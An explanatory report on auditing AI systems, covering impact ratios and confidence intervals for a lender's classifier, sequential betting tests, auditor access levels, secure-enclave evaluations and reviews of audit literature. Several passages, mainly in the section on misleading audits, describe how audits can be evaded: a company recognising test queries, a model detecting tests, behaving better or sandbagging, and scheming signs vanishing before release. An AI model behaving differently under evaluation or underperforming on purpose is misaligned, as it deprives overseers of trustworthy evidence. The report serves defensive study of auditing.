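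The impact ratio is 22.5% ÷ 30% = 0.75, below the board's limit of 0.8. The ratio alone doesn't show the cause. The officers found 50% of the men's applications sound but only 40% of the women's, so even a classifier that selected every sound application and no others would have a ratio of 0.80. But this classifier selects 54% of the men's sound applications and only 45% of the women's. If that difference is real, women with sound applications wait longer because of the classifier's errors.

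The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditors count. The classifier sends 70% of men and 77.5% of women to the slow queue, and dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives 0.90, which looks acceptable. Many auditors therefore also look at differences. The gap between selection rates, here 7.5 percentage points, is called the *statistical parity* or *demographic parity* gap, and it is the same size whichever outcome they count. The gap between sensitivities, here 9 percentage points, is called the *equal opportunity* gap.

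### How much the sample can show

Another 400 applications would have given a somewhat different ratio. To estimate how different, auditors use the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is approximately

√(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*m*)

where the classifier selected *a* out of *n* people in one group and *b* out of *m* in the other. With 45 out of 200 and 60 out of 200, the standard error is 0.17. Multiplying and dividing 0.75 by e^(1.96 × 0.17), which is about 1.40, gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.05. (If auditors repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true ratio.) The data are consistent with a severe disparity, and also with none.

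Suppose the auditors collect ten times as much data and find the same rates, 450 out of 2,000 women and 600 out of 2,000 men. The interval shrinks to between 0.675 and 0.833. The whole interval is below 1, which is good evidence that the classifier selects women less often. But the interval still includes 0.8, so the auditors can't say whether the lender has breached its limit. At these rates, they would need about 5,300 applications from each sex before the top of the interval fell below 0.8.

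The board therefore has to decide how to treat an interval that includes 0.8. One rule is to fail the lender only if the whole interval is below 0.8, in which case it passes with 2,000 applications from each sex. Another is to pass it only if the whole interval is above 0.8, in which case it fails. Under the first rule, a lender benefits from keeping the sample small, because a wide interval almost never lies entirely below the limit. Under the second, it has a reason to supply more data, though even a perfectly fair classifier could fail if few people applied. A third option is to report the result as undetermined and extend the audit. Similarly, when numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, or from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. The lender could pool several quarters, provided it hadn't changed the classifier.

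Collecting more data doesn't help an audit if the data is unrepresentative. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, using a language model to flag toxic online comments. They divided the comments among 20 simulated auditors, each of whom estimated the difference, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the rates at which the model flagged comments about two groups. When every auditor had a similar mix of comments, the estimates were close to the true value, and their 5th and 95th percentiles were 0.14 apart. When the mixes differed greatly, those percentiles were 1.81 apart, and many auditors got the direction of the difference wrong.

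Averaging the 20 estimates doesn't fix this, because some auditors have hardly any comments about one of the groups. Biswas and colleagues instead add up the raw counts and calculate one difference from the totals. This gives the right answer as long as the auditors' combined comments represent the people the model serves. If the lender's auditors took applications only from city branches, the totals would still leave out applicants from elsewhere.

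### When auditors find no failures

The auditors also check whether the system still attaches decisions to the wrong files. They run 3,000 randomly chosen applications through it and find no mix-ups.

A model that passes every test may still fail sometimes. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* for which that chance is at least 5% is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 3,000 tests and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%.

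For a lender with 1,000 applications a day, that allows one mix-up a day. The same perfect test result would allow 1,000 failures a day in a system that makes a million decisions a day. To show with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million, auditors would need about three million tests with no failures.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A fraudster may submit hundreds of variations of an application until one gets through, so a random sample with no failures is little evidence of how the system would handle him.

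### Running the same audit twice

Repeating an audit with the same model and records should give the same result, but different computers can round scores differently. If a classifier approves loans at a threshold of 0.8, a rounding difference can move an application's score from 0.79999 to 0.80001 and get the loan approved.

Zhang and Chu, whose employment classifier failed an audit in 32-bit arithmetic and passed in an 8-bit format, systematically tested the effect of numerical settings. They kept the trained models, records, thresholds and audit code the same and ran the models under different settings. The records came from four public datasets, on income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission. They tested three conventional kinds of classifier and two language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters, on processors from NVIDIA, AMD and Apple.

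They separated two kinds of change. The first affects only the arithmetic, such as rounding numbers before multiplying them to save time. The second covers compact formats such as the 8-bit one, which can also round the model's stored weights or involve different software.

The smaller language model made 204,204 decisions. Strict 32-bit arithmetic gave the same decisions as the more precise 64-bit reference on three graphics processors. A faster setting called TF32 changed 41 decisions on one NVIDIA processor and 39 on another. Only about 38% of the decisions changed on at least one of these two processors were changed on both. An 8-bit format changed 3,654 decisions, or 1.8%.

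Changing only the arithmetic never changed a pass or fail result in the tests Zhang and Chu had fixed in advance. When they weighted the census records to represent the population, one result did change, because a gap of 0.04999 rose to 0.0501, over their tolerance of 0.05. The compact formats changed some results, but no setting changed the outcome of a four-fifths test.

For the smaller language model and two of the conventional classifiers, compact formats changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail results whose 95% interval included the tolerance, and none of the other 43. Zhang and Chu chose this comparison after seeing the data, but they fixed the rule in advance for the larger language model and found a similar pattern, with changes in 2 of the 5 results whose interval included the tolerance and none of the other 15. Retraining also caused more variation than arithmetic did. When they retrained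 one of the conventional classifiers from a different random starting point, 6 of its 60 results changed.

An auditor with a clear result can therefore worry less about numerical settings than about sampling. The lender's auditors need to pay more attention to those settings because their interval includes 0.8. Which processor handles an application may also matter a great deal to an individual applicant near the threshold, even if the group totals barely change.

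Zhang and Chu propose that auditors list the acceptable settings before they score anything, run the model at least twice under each, and report the range of results separately from the sampling interval. The auditor should draw up the list, because a company could otherwise choose the setting under which it passes. The extra cost is small for a model of this size. On rented hardware, strict 32-bit arithmetic cost about $42 per million decisions, compared with $10 for TF32.

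### Communicating the result

The fourth stage has the least support from software. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* found 390 tools, of which 2 were for communicating audit results and 13 were for advocacy. The shortage may not matter much, because most of the work at this stage is writing and persuasion, but it suggests that developers of audit tools have focused on the other stages.

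The lender's auditors could write their main finding like this: "From July to September, version 4.2 of the classifier, with a threshold of 0.8, selected women for fast approval at 0.75 times the rate of men (400 applications, 95% interval 0.54 to 1.05). This sample is too small to establish whether the classifier meets the board's limit of 0.8." A board told only that the classifier "failed the four-fifths test", as the point estimate did, could spend months repairing a disparity that doesn't exist, and one told only that there was "no significant disparity" could leave a serious one in place.

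The report should include the confusion matrices for men and women, since readers can calculate every measure above from them except calibration. It should also give the scope note, the standard, the sampling method, the numerical settings and the date. With these, another auditor can repeat the work and the lender can find the source of the problem. If women with sound applications score lower because the classifier penalises career breaks, for example, the developer can retrain it without that information and the auditors can test the new version.

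*Can AI be Accountable?* holds that accountability must include sanctions. It treats advocacy as the stage that supplies them, because auditors then inform an audience that can press for change. The board that hired the auditors can order a repair itself, but outside auditors with no contract usually have to persuade a regulator, a newspaper or the lender's customers to care. They therefore need a finding that people without statistical training can understand.

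### Auditing a generative model

Suppose the lender also has a chatbot that tells applicants why they are waiting and what they could do about it. The auditors can follow the same four stages, but the chatbot's open-ended answers make its performance harder to measure.

Auditors first need prompts. A random sample of real conversations is best for estimating how often the chatbot fails in use. Prompts that auditors write to provoke failures are better for finding rare and serious faults. The failure rate on those prompts isn't the rate ordinary customers experience, so auditors should report the two rates separately.

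Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Auditors therefore ask each question several times. But 300 questions asked ten times each provide less information than 3,000 different questions, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Applying the rule of three to all 3,000 answers would make the chatbot look safer than the evidence supports.

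The auditors then write instructions for grading the answers, such as "fail any answer that gives a reason for the delay that isn't in the applicant's file". Human graders are slow and sometimes disagree. Another language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it also makes mistakes and may miss the same errors the chatbot makes. In either case, auditors need to know the grader's own sensitivity and specificity. They can estimate both by having experts check a random sample of the answers the grader passed and of those it failed.

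With those figures they can correct the result:

true failure rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader flags 90% of bad answers, passes 95% of good ones, and flags 8% of all answers, the true failure rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 3.5%, so most of the flagged answers were good. When failures are rare, a small change in the grader's accuracy can change this estimate a lot. If the grader passes 93% of good answers instead of 95%, the estimate falls to 1.2%. An auditor who has checked the grader on only a hundred good answers can't tell 93% from 95%, and so can't say whether the chatbot fails once in 30 answers or once in 80.

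Grading errors also affect results in which no failures are flagged. If the grader detects only 60% of failures, 3,000 independent, unflagged answers are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.17%, compared with 0.1% for a perfect grader.

### Audits that continue after launch

The lender's applicants will change over the next year, and the classifier may change too. Repeating the test every month to account for this raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 12 monthly tests on fresh data have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) of producing at least one, even if the classifier is perfectly fair throughout.

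Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, developed a test that auditors can check as often as they like. Imagine a sceptic who believes that the classifier favours one sex. She starts with $1 and bets on pairs of applications, one from a man and one from a woman, before she sees the classifier's decisions. After each pair, she multiplies her money by

1 + *λ*(*Y*₁ − *Y*₂)

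where *Y*₁ is 1 if the classifier selects the man and 0 if it doesn't, and *Y*₂ is the same for the woman. The stake, *λ*, is the part of her money that she risks. With a stake of 0.2, she gains 20% when the classifier selects only the man, loses 20% when it selects only the woman, and breaks even otherwise. A formula adjusts the stake from the results so far, and a negative stake is a bet that the classifier favours women.

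If the classifier selects men and women at the same rate, the sceptic can't expect to make money however she bets. Her chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. So if the auditors raise the alarm when she reaches $20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the system, even if they check her winnings after every application.

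If the classifier is unfair, her money tends to grow. With the lender's selection rates of 30% and 22.5% and a constant stake of 0.2, she would reach $20 after about 410 pairs on average.

That test detects any difference, however small, but the lender may only care about gaps above some tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. Chugg and colleagues therefore subtract the tolerance inside the brackets and run two games, one betting on men and the other on women, with an alarm if either one turns $1 into $40. Halving the distance between the true gap and the tolerance roughly quadruples the time this takes. The lender's gap of 7.5 points is only 2.5 points above the tolerance, so even with the best constant stake the sceptic would need about 4,500 pairs.

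Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with a standard test repeated on successive batches of credit, census and health insurance data. The repeated test was occasionally faster, but only when its false alarm rate was above 50%. A stricter version, which required stronger evidence from each successive batch, was usually slower than betting. In another experiment, they switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps. Betting detected the change and kept its guarantee against false alarms, while even the stricter version of the standard test sometimes exceeded its 10% limit on false alarms. The betting method can still miss a short-lived disparity.

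The sceptic can also never prove that a classifier is fair, because failing to win money doesn't prove fairness. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes a test that can end in a pass. After each query, the auditor compares how well the data fit the best explanation with a gap above the tolerance and the best one with a gap within it. If one fits much better, the auditor stops and declares a violation or a pass accordingly. If the auditor runs out of queries or money first, the result is inconclusive. Unlike Chugg and colleagues, Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim an exact limit on the rate of false alarms.

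They tested this on models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, with a tolerance of 5 points between men and women and a maximum of 4,000 queries. They ran each audit 20 times and compared the results with those of an ordinary test that used every available query. The table shows two of the models, one for each dataset. Both exceeded the tolerance on the measures listed.

| Dataset and measure | True gap | Average queries | Correct, sequential | Correct, fixed sample |
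|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, selection rate | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 100% |
| California census, selection rate | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 100% |
| Adult, sensitivity | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 100% |

The sequential audits that didn't find these violations were all inconclusive, so none of them passed a model that should have failed. Stopping early saves many queries when the violation is large, but when it is close to the tolerance, the auditor may use thousands of queries without reaching a conclusion. The lender's gap in selection rates is also 7.5 points, so if its board adopts a 5-point tolerance and a limit of 4,000 queries, the board should decide in advance what happens to the classifier if the audit reaches that limit without a result.

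## How much access does an auditor need, and how can an audit mislead?

The lender's auditors had the classifier's scores, a year of complaints and staff to interview. Many auditors can only send questions to a public website. Auditors' access limits what they can conclude and affects how easily a company could fool them. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the level and type of access the evaluators had, so readers often can't judge either effect.

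### What each kind of access can establish

With *black-box access*, auditors can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, but not what happens in between. At the lender, they could count fast approvals and calculate the impact ratio, but they wouldn't learn why a woman with a sound application ended up in the slow queue.

*Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the classifier's scores. Applicants who scored 0.79 and 0.20 both wait ten days, but their scores show how far each was from the 0.8 threshold. If most of the women with sound applications scored just below 0.8, a slightly lower threshold would help them, whereas scores of 0.20 would mean the classifier has a more serious problem. For a language model, the equivalent might be the probability it gives each possible next word.

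*White-box access* covers the model's full internals, including its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Auditors can trace which details, such as a career break, lowered an applicant's score. They can also calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for rare failures that random testing would probably miss. White-box access also lets them *fine-tune* the model, or train it a little further. If a chatbot that refuses to help with fraud starts helping after a few training examples, the ability was already in the model, and anyone who stole the weights could bring it out the same way.

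Auditors can learn things from documents and staff that no test of the current system would show. The lender's auditors learned from an engineer that the system had once attached decisions to the wrong files, and 3,000 tests run a year later found no trace of the error. Records can also show how the developer trained the model, what its own tests found and which other versions exist. But records describe what people did or meant to do, so auditors still need to check the running system.

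Brundage and colleagues add that auditors sometimes need a version of the model without its safeguards, to learn how much harm could result if the safeguards fail. When a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them query a model and see its outputs. Recent audits of the most advanced systems had mostly relied on this kind of access. White-box access, which lets auditors examine a model's internals, allows stronger attacks, closer study of how the model works, and fine-tuning. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to materials such as code, training data and documentation. Apollo Research, which contributed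 to the paper, says that looking inside a model gives greater confidence in claims that it is safe.

In the blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, who does black-box audits for a living, disagrees with the paper and calls it a "weird result" of academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. Outsiders can test a public product without asking permission, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they exposed errors in commercial image software. If only white-box audits counted, a company could avoid being audited by refusing access.

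Both sides have a point, because black-box access is often enough to expose a problem but rarely enough to give strong reassurance. One bad output proves that a fault exists, however little the auditor knows about the model. It is harder to show that a model has no faults, since even a thousand good outputs are weaker evidence of that, and this is where deeper access helps most.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system and works for any kind of model. It also describes the results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the company treats the auditor like any other user.

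### How a company can pass a test and behave differently elsewhere

The lender's classifier selected 60 of the 200 men in the sample for fast approval and 45 of the 200 women. Suppose outside auditors had submitted those 400 applications through the lender's website, and the lender recognised them. The lender could change 15 of the women's results from slow to fast, and the auditors would calculate a gap of zero. Their calculation would not reveal that every real customer was still treated as before.

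Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study this kind of manipulation in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. They point out that regulators usually have to tell a platform about an audit in advance. They also cite inconsistencies in data Meta gave to scientists, and differences in how Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved before and during a study of polarisation. Such discrepancies can come from mistakes or routine changes, so they don't prove deceit, but they still make a study's results less reliable.

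The auditors could send the same 400 applications again later and see whether the answers had changed. This forces the lender to stick to those 400 answers, but it can still do what it likes with everyone else. If the auditors test the same share *q* of the men's and women's applications, then

true gap = *q* × (gap in the audit) + (1 − *q*) × (gap among everyone else)

If auditors test 4% of 10,000 applications (*q* = 4%), half from men and half from women, and find no gap, the true gap could still be as large as 96 percentage points. To guarantee a gap below 5 points when the lender could decide the untested applications in any way, they would have to test more than 95% of the applications. The confidence intervals in an ordinary audit are much narrower because they assume that the lender uses the same classifier for everyone.

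A real lender couldn't go that far without customers noticing, and its model may be too simple to allow it. Suppose the auditors know that the lender approves everyone above a certain income, and that there are 1,000 possible income levels. They can find the cut-off with ten queries, each halving the remaining range. After that, the lender can't move the cut-off without contradicting an earlier answer.

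*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proved that carefully chosen queries are no better than random sampling when a model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers. With such a model, an auditor learns nothing about the answer to one application from the answer to another. In tests on common kinds of classifier, the scope for manipulation was closely related to flexibility, measured by how well a kind of model can fit random labels. Large, flexible models, which companies commonly use, were particularly hard to audit robustly. The results apply to yes-or-no classifiers. Godinot and colleagues hope they will persuade lawmakers to give regulators more than black-box access.

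### What the auditors' own data can reveal

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest another way to catch a platform that fakes fairness. Auditors collect their own examples, labelled with the right answers, and check both whether the platform's answers are fair and whether they are about as accurate as an honest model's would be. Faking fairness usually requires giving some wrong answers, and too many would look suspicious.

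The loan officers judged all 400 applications, and the honest classifier disagreed with them on 105, or 26%, so the auditors have to tolerate at least that much disagreement. Suppose they set the limit at 28%, or 112 applications. If the lender gives fast approval to 15 more women whose applications the officers found unsound, disagreements rise to 120 and the auditors catch it.

But the classifier had also left 44 women with sound applications in the slow queue. If the lender picks its 15 from these women, disagreements fall to 90, and its fake answers look better than its honest ones.

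To do that reliably, the lender would need to know the officers' judgements. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a platform that knows what the auditor expects can always give answers that look both fair and honest, as long as such answers exist. A platform can therefore fool auditors who rely on a public dataset, so auditors should keep their own data secret.

Auditors can miss cheating even when they keep their test data secret. In one mathematical model, the chance of detection depends on how far the auditors' known answers are from passing the fairness test, compared with how much error the auditors tolerate. If the known answers already pass, the chance is zero. It rises to certainty when the distance equals the tolerance. Models make many mistakes on hard tasks even without cheating, so auditors must tolerate more error on those tasks, which leaves more room to cheat.

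Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the platform receives all the queries at once and recognises them. Auditors can make cheating harder by sending queries one at a time from ordinary accounts, or by collecting decisions that real customers have already received.

### Does the public get the audited model?

A company may replace an audited model without meaning to deceive anyone, perhaps to save money. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors develop "statistical model signatures" to confirm that the deployed model is the one they audited.

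For a classifier, auditors can keep a copy of the version they audited, run a random sample of recent applications through it, and compare the results with the decisions customers received. By the rule of three, if all 300 comparisons in a sample match, the audited and deployed versions probably disagree on no more than about 1% of applications.

This test can also detect harmless changes. In Zhang and Chu's experiments, an 8-bit format changed 1.8% of a language model's decisions, which 300 comparisons would almost certainly detect. The TF32 setting changed only about 0.02%, which 300 comparisons would detect about 6% of the time. A mismatch is a reason to ask the company what changed.

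Chatbots need a different test because their answers are partly random. Suppose auditors ask the audited chatbot and the public one to name a fruit, 100 times each. The audited chatbot answers "apple" 60 times and the public one 40 times. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the auditors mix all 200 answers together and repeatedly split them at random into two groups of 100. A difference of 20 or more appears in fewer than 1% of the splits, so the chatbots probably aren't the same. In practice, auditors would use many questions and allow for the number of comparisons. They could still miss a model that behaves differently only for one customer or after a secret phrase.

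Even when the audited model is the same as the public one, it sometimes behaves differently in a test. Test questions can look artificial, with invented names and unusually tidy situations, and a model may detect this and behave better than it would with real users. It may also *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse than it can, for example to stay below a threshold that would trigger restrictions. Comparing the public model with the audited one won't reveal either problem. More realistic tests and access to the model's internals can help.

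Testing only the finished model may not be enough. In a July 2026 essay, which MINT Research summarises, Apollo Research argues that signs of scheming can appear partway through training and no longer be visible by release. Apollo wants outside assessors to examine intermediate versions of the model, training data, and records of how the developer responded to warning signs.

### When an audit is right about a part but wrong about the whole

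An audit can also mislead when nothing is deliberately hidden. Brundage and colleagues describe four forms of abstraction error, in which auditors judge the whole by one of its parts.

An audit can mislead by covering only a company's most visible system, which may not be its riskiest. Suppose auditors carefully test the chatbot on a bank's website and find it safe. The bank also gives its staff a version that can change customers' records, and nobody tests that one. The finding about the public chatbot is correct, but it is weak evidence that the bank's use of AI is safe overall. Brundage and colleagues call this *portfolio blindness*.

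*Configuration drift* happens when a company changes the system around an audited model. The bank might let its chatbot move money between accounts, or loosen a filter that was blocking too many harmless questions. The chatbot can then do more damage than it could at the time of the audit, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. Suppose the chatbot will tell callers the name of their first school, which seems harmless, and a separate tool resets the password of anyone who can name that school. Each passes its own audit, but a thief can use them together to take over an account. Conversely, good controls around a risky model may keep the system safe.

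Finally, an audit of the product alone can miss insecure internal systems. A developer might check every user's identity and watch for abuse, yet keep the model's weights on a server where any contractor can copy them. A thief could then run the model without any of the protections the auditors tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have had intellectual property related to AI research stolen.

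These errors are the main reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies. Such audits are expensive and would be excessive for a lender with one classifier. A narrower audit is fine if the auditors clearly report what they left out.

### When findings should expire

To keep people from relying on outdated findings, Brundage and colleagues want each certification to name the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system, and to define which changes require a new review. After such a change, the certification should be flagged or downgraded until someone has reviewed the change.

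The auditors could write that their finding covers version 4.2 of the lender's classifier at a threshold of 0.8, and lapses if the lender retrains the classifier, changes the threshold or starts offering business loans. They should also add an expiry date, perhaps a year away, because the mix of applicants can change gradually even if the lender changes nothing.

Different audit findings go out of date at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, checking others after a new release or a serious incident, and monitoring fast-changing settings automatically. There is still no agreement on how much a model must change before it needs a new audit. If the rule is too strict, a company that updates its chatbot every week will never have a valid certificate, but if it is too loose, a certificate may remain valid after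 the product has changed too much for the audit's findings to apply.

### How AVERI tested a Google model without revealing the questions

An audit requires trust on both sides. An auditor who sends test questions through a company's ordinary interface has to trust the company not to keep them and train on them. If the company gives deeper access by handing over its weights, it risks losing something very expensive to make. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods handled this badly and were particularly poor at protecting the evaluators' secrets.

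On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test designed to protect both sides (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from an earlier generation.

The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) describes a set of 24,000 human-written prompts, some of which MLCommons holds in reserve to replace old ones. AVERI used reserve prompts that no model had processed, covering subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

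The test ran in a *secure enclave*, a protected environment in which the hardware encrypts everything in memory. The chip creates a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, so even the owner of the computer can't read what is inside. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software the enclave is running, a process known as *attestation*. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure:

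1. One party starts an enclave on a cloud service. In this case it was on Google Cloud, with a single NVIDIA H100 processor.
2. Both parties ask for the signed fingerprint and check that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
3. The company uploads its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads its prompts and test code. Everything travels over encrypted connections.
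4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either can black out secret parts, but a program checks that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
5. Once both parties approve, the enclave runs the model on the prompts and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them. Then it shuts down.

In the pilot, only AVERI could decrypt the prompts and the model's answers, so Google couldn't read them. AVERI's staff graded the answers but couldn't see the model's weights. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test of the same model, using its own private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore.

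This went much further than an earlier trial. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried the same software in 2024, but with a public dataset and GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download.

The protection in the pilot was weaker than the full procedure is meant to provide. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that the code used only approved functions. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code to confirm that the fingerprint was right, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud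 provider and the chip maker collude against them, but in this pilot Google was both the cloud provider and the company being tested.

Keeping the prompts secret makes it much harder for a company to train on them or prepare flattering answers, but it doesn't prove that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. Google knew that everything sent to the enclave was part of a test, so a dishonest company in its position could have loaded a better-behaved model. To rule that out, AVERI would need to compare the model in the enclave with the public one, using prompts it didn't mind revealing.

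Trask and colleagues report that the main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review, and that the extra computing was less than 5%. They next want to try larger models that need many processors.

AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's summary of AVERI's own account. Neither organisation published a safety score, so the public knows only that the test took place, not how Google's model did on the unseen questions.

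## What has the research literature audited so far?

Three reviews have counted published audits, and the two that sorted them by subject found far more audits of search engines than of generative models. Many people now picture an AI audit as a test of a generative model for harmful answers, like Google DeepMind's pilot. One complaint about the research literature is that it is young and has concentrated on such tests, above all for bias and toxicity (insults, threats, slurs and the like), while neglecting classifiers in fields such as medicine. This complaint fits audits of language models better than it fits the literature as a whole, although the evidence on language models is thinner.

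### What the reviews counted

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviews audits of algorithms in general, including search engines and price-setting software. Bandy searched a database of academic papers for phrases such as "algorithm audit" and "algorithmic bias", added papers from citations and reviewers' suggestions, and kept 62 of about 540. Each study had to present evidence about a system in commercial or public use. The oldest dates from 2012, and 43 of the 62 appeared in 2018 or later, so the field is young.

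Bandy sorted the studies by the main problem they looked for. The largest group, 29 studies, looked for *distortion*, where a system misrepresents the world, for example by favouring one party's news in search results. Another 21 looked for discrimination, 7 for wrong predictions or classifications, and 5 for misuse of personal information or other people's content. Only two studies covered language processing, compared with five on computer vision and four on criminal justice.

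Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, mostly by reading through computing conference proceedings. About a fifth discuss auditing without auditing a system. The review counts words but doesn't classify the other studies by subject. Some form of "bias" appears in 29% of the abstracts, "fair" or "fairness" in 23%, terms for health or medicine in 12.5%, and terms for social media in 11.9%. Among the 263 studies with author-chosen keywords, five list policing, three list welfare and three list "generative". These figures are only a rough guide to what researchers audited, because an abstract can mention health even if the researchers never tested a hospital's model.

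*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) is the largest count of audit studies that codes them by subject. It follows Bandy's method but includes only studies of systems that the public can use directly. The researchers screened 3,590 papers and kept 176, published up to the end of 2024.

| Subject of the audit | Bandy, 62 studies | Urman and colleagues, 176 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 25 (40%) | 78 (44%) |
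| Recommendation | 8 (13%) | 55 (31%) |
| Advertising | 12 (19%) | 20 (11%) |
| Pricing or online shopping | 5 (8%) | 10 (6%) |
| Generative AI | no category | 13 (7%) |
| Computer vision | 5 (8%) | no category |
| Criminal justice | 4 (6%) | outside the scope |
| Other | 3 (5%) | 5 (3%) |

The second column adds up to slightly more than 176 because some studies have two subjects. In every year since 2018, distortion was the main problem in over two thirds of the studies. Audits of generative AI first appeared in 2023 and were becoming more common.

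Urman and colleagues also found that research has concentrated on a few platforms, countries and languages. Sixty-seven studies audited Google Search and 31 audited YouTube, but only two audited Instagram. A hundred studies included data from the United States, while Germany, the next most common country, appeared in 24. English was a language of study in 132, Chinese in five and Hindi in none. Of the 38 studies that looked at gender, 32 treated it as having two categories. These gaps limit the conclusions that the findings support, because a ranking algorithm has different material to choose from in each language and may produce very different results.

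### How the searches shaped the counts

Each review had a sensible reason for its limits, but those limits tend to leave out specialised classifiers. Urman and colleagues wanted to compare countries, so they chose systems that researchers anywhere could access. That excludes police face recognition and would also exclude the hospital's sepsis alarm. Birhane and colleagues didn't search general science journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, or journals in economics and sociology. Their count also wouldn't include a doctor's test of the alarm published in a medical journal.

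The choice of search words also matters, because searching for terms related to bias probably makes the share of bias studies in the results too high. For about a third of their collection, Birhane and colleagues relied on six words in titles, including "bias" and "fairness". Bandy's search terms included "algorithmic discrimination" and "algorithmic fairness".

Researchers may also do similar work without calling it auditing. Urman and colleagues suspect that the count of 13 for generative AI is too low, because researchers who test these models often use other terms. In medicine, a study of how a diagnostic model performs at a new hospital is usually called "external validation". The counts therefore depend partly on which researchers use the word "audit".

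### How the early tests of language models worked

Before chatbots, language models continued whatever text they received. The best-known toxicity test, RealToxicityPrompts, comes from that period. Gehman and colleagues released it in 2020 with about 100,000 sentence openings taken from web text. The tester gives the model an opening, collects 25 continuations, and uses a program called Perspective to score each one from 0 to 1 for toxicity. One reported result is the share of openings for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

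That result depends heavily on the number of tries. If each continuation independently has a 3% chance of reaching 0.5, the chance that at least one of 25 does so is 1 − 0.97^25, or 53%. A model can therefore fail on about half the openings even though 97% of its continuations are inoffensive.

Two other tests measure stereotyping. CrowS-Pairs, which Nangia and colleagues released in 2020, contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that are nearly identical except for the group they mention, such as "Women are bad drivers" and "Men are bad drivers" (an invented example). The tester checks which sentence the model rates as more probable, scoring only the words that the two sentences share so that how common the word "women" is does not affect the result. A model with no overall preference would rate the more stereotyped sentence as more probable half the time.

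StereoSet, by Nadeem and colleagues, adds a third, meaningless option, because a model that chose at random would also look unbiased. It gives each model a language score *L*, the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one, and a stereotype score *S*, the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. The combined score is

*L* × min(*S*, 100 − *S*) ÷ 50

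A model with *L* = 90 and *S* = 60 scores 90 × 40 ÷ 50 = 72. A perfect model scores 100, one that always chooses the stereotype scores 0, and one that chooses at random scores 50.

These tests are easy to run, but in 2021 Blodgett and colleagues found that many of the sentence pairs in the datasets expressed no clear stereotype or differed in ways unrelated to the group. The tests also require the model's probabilities, a form of grey-box access that many commercial chatbots don't offer. And the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences about drivers are weak evidence of how it would treat a woman who asks for help with car insurance.

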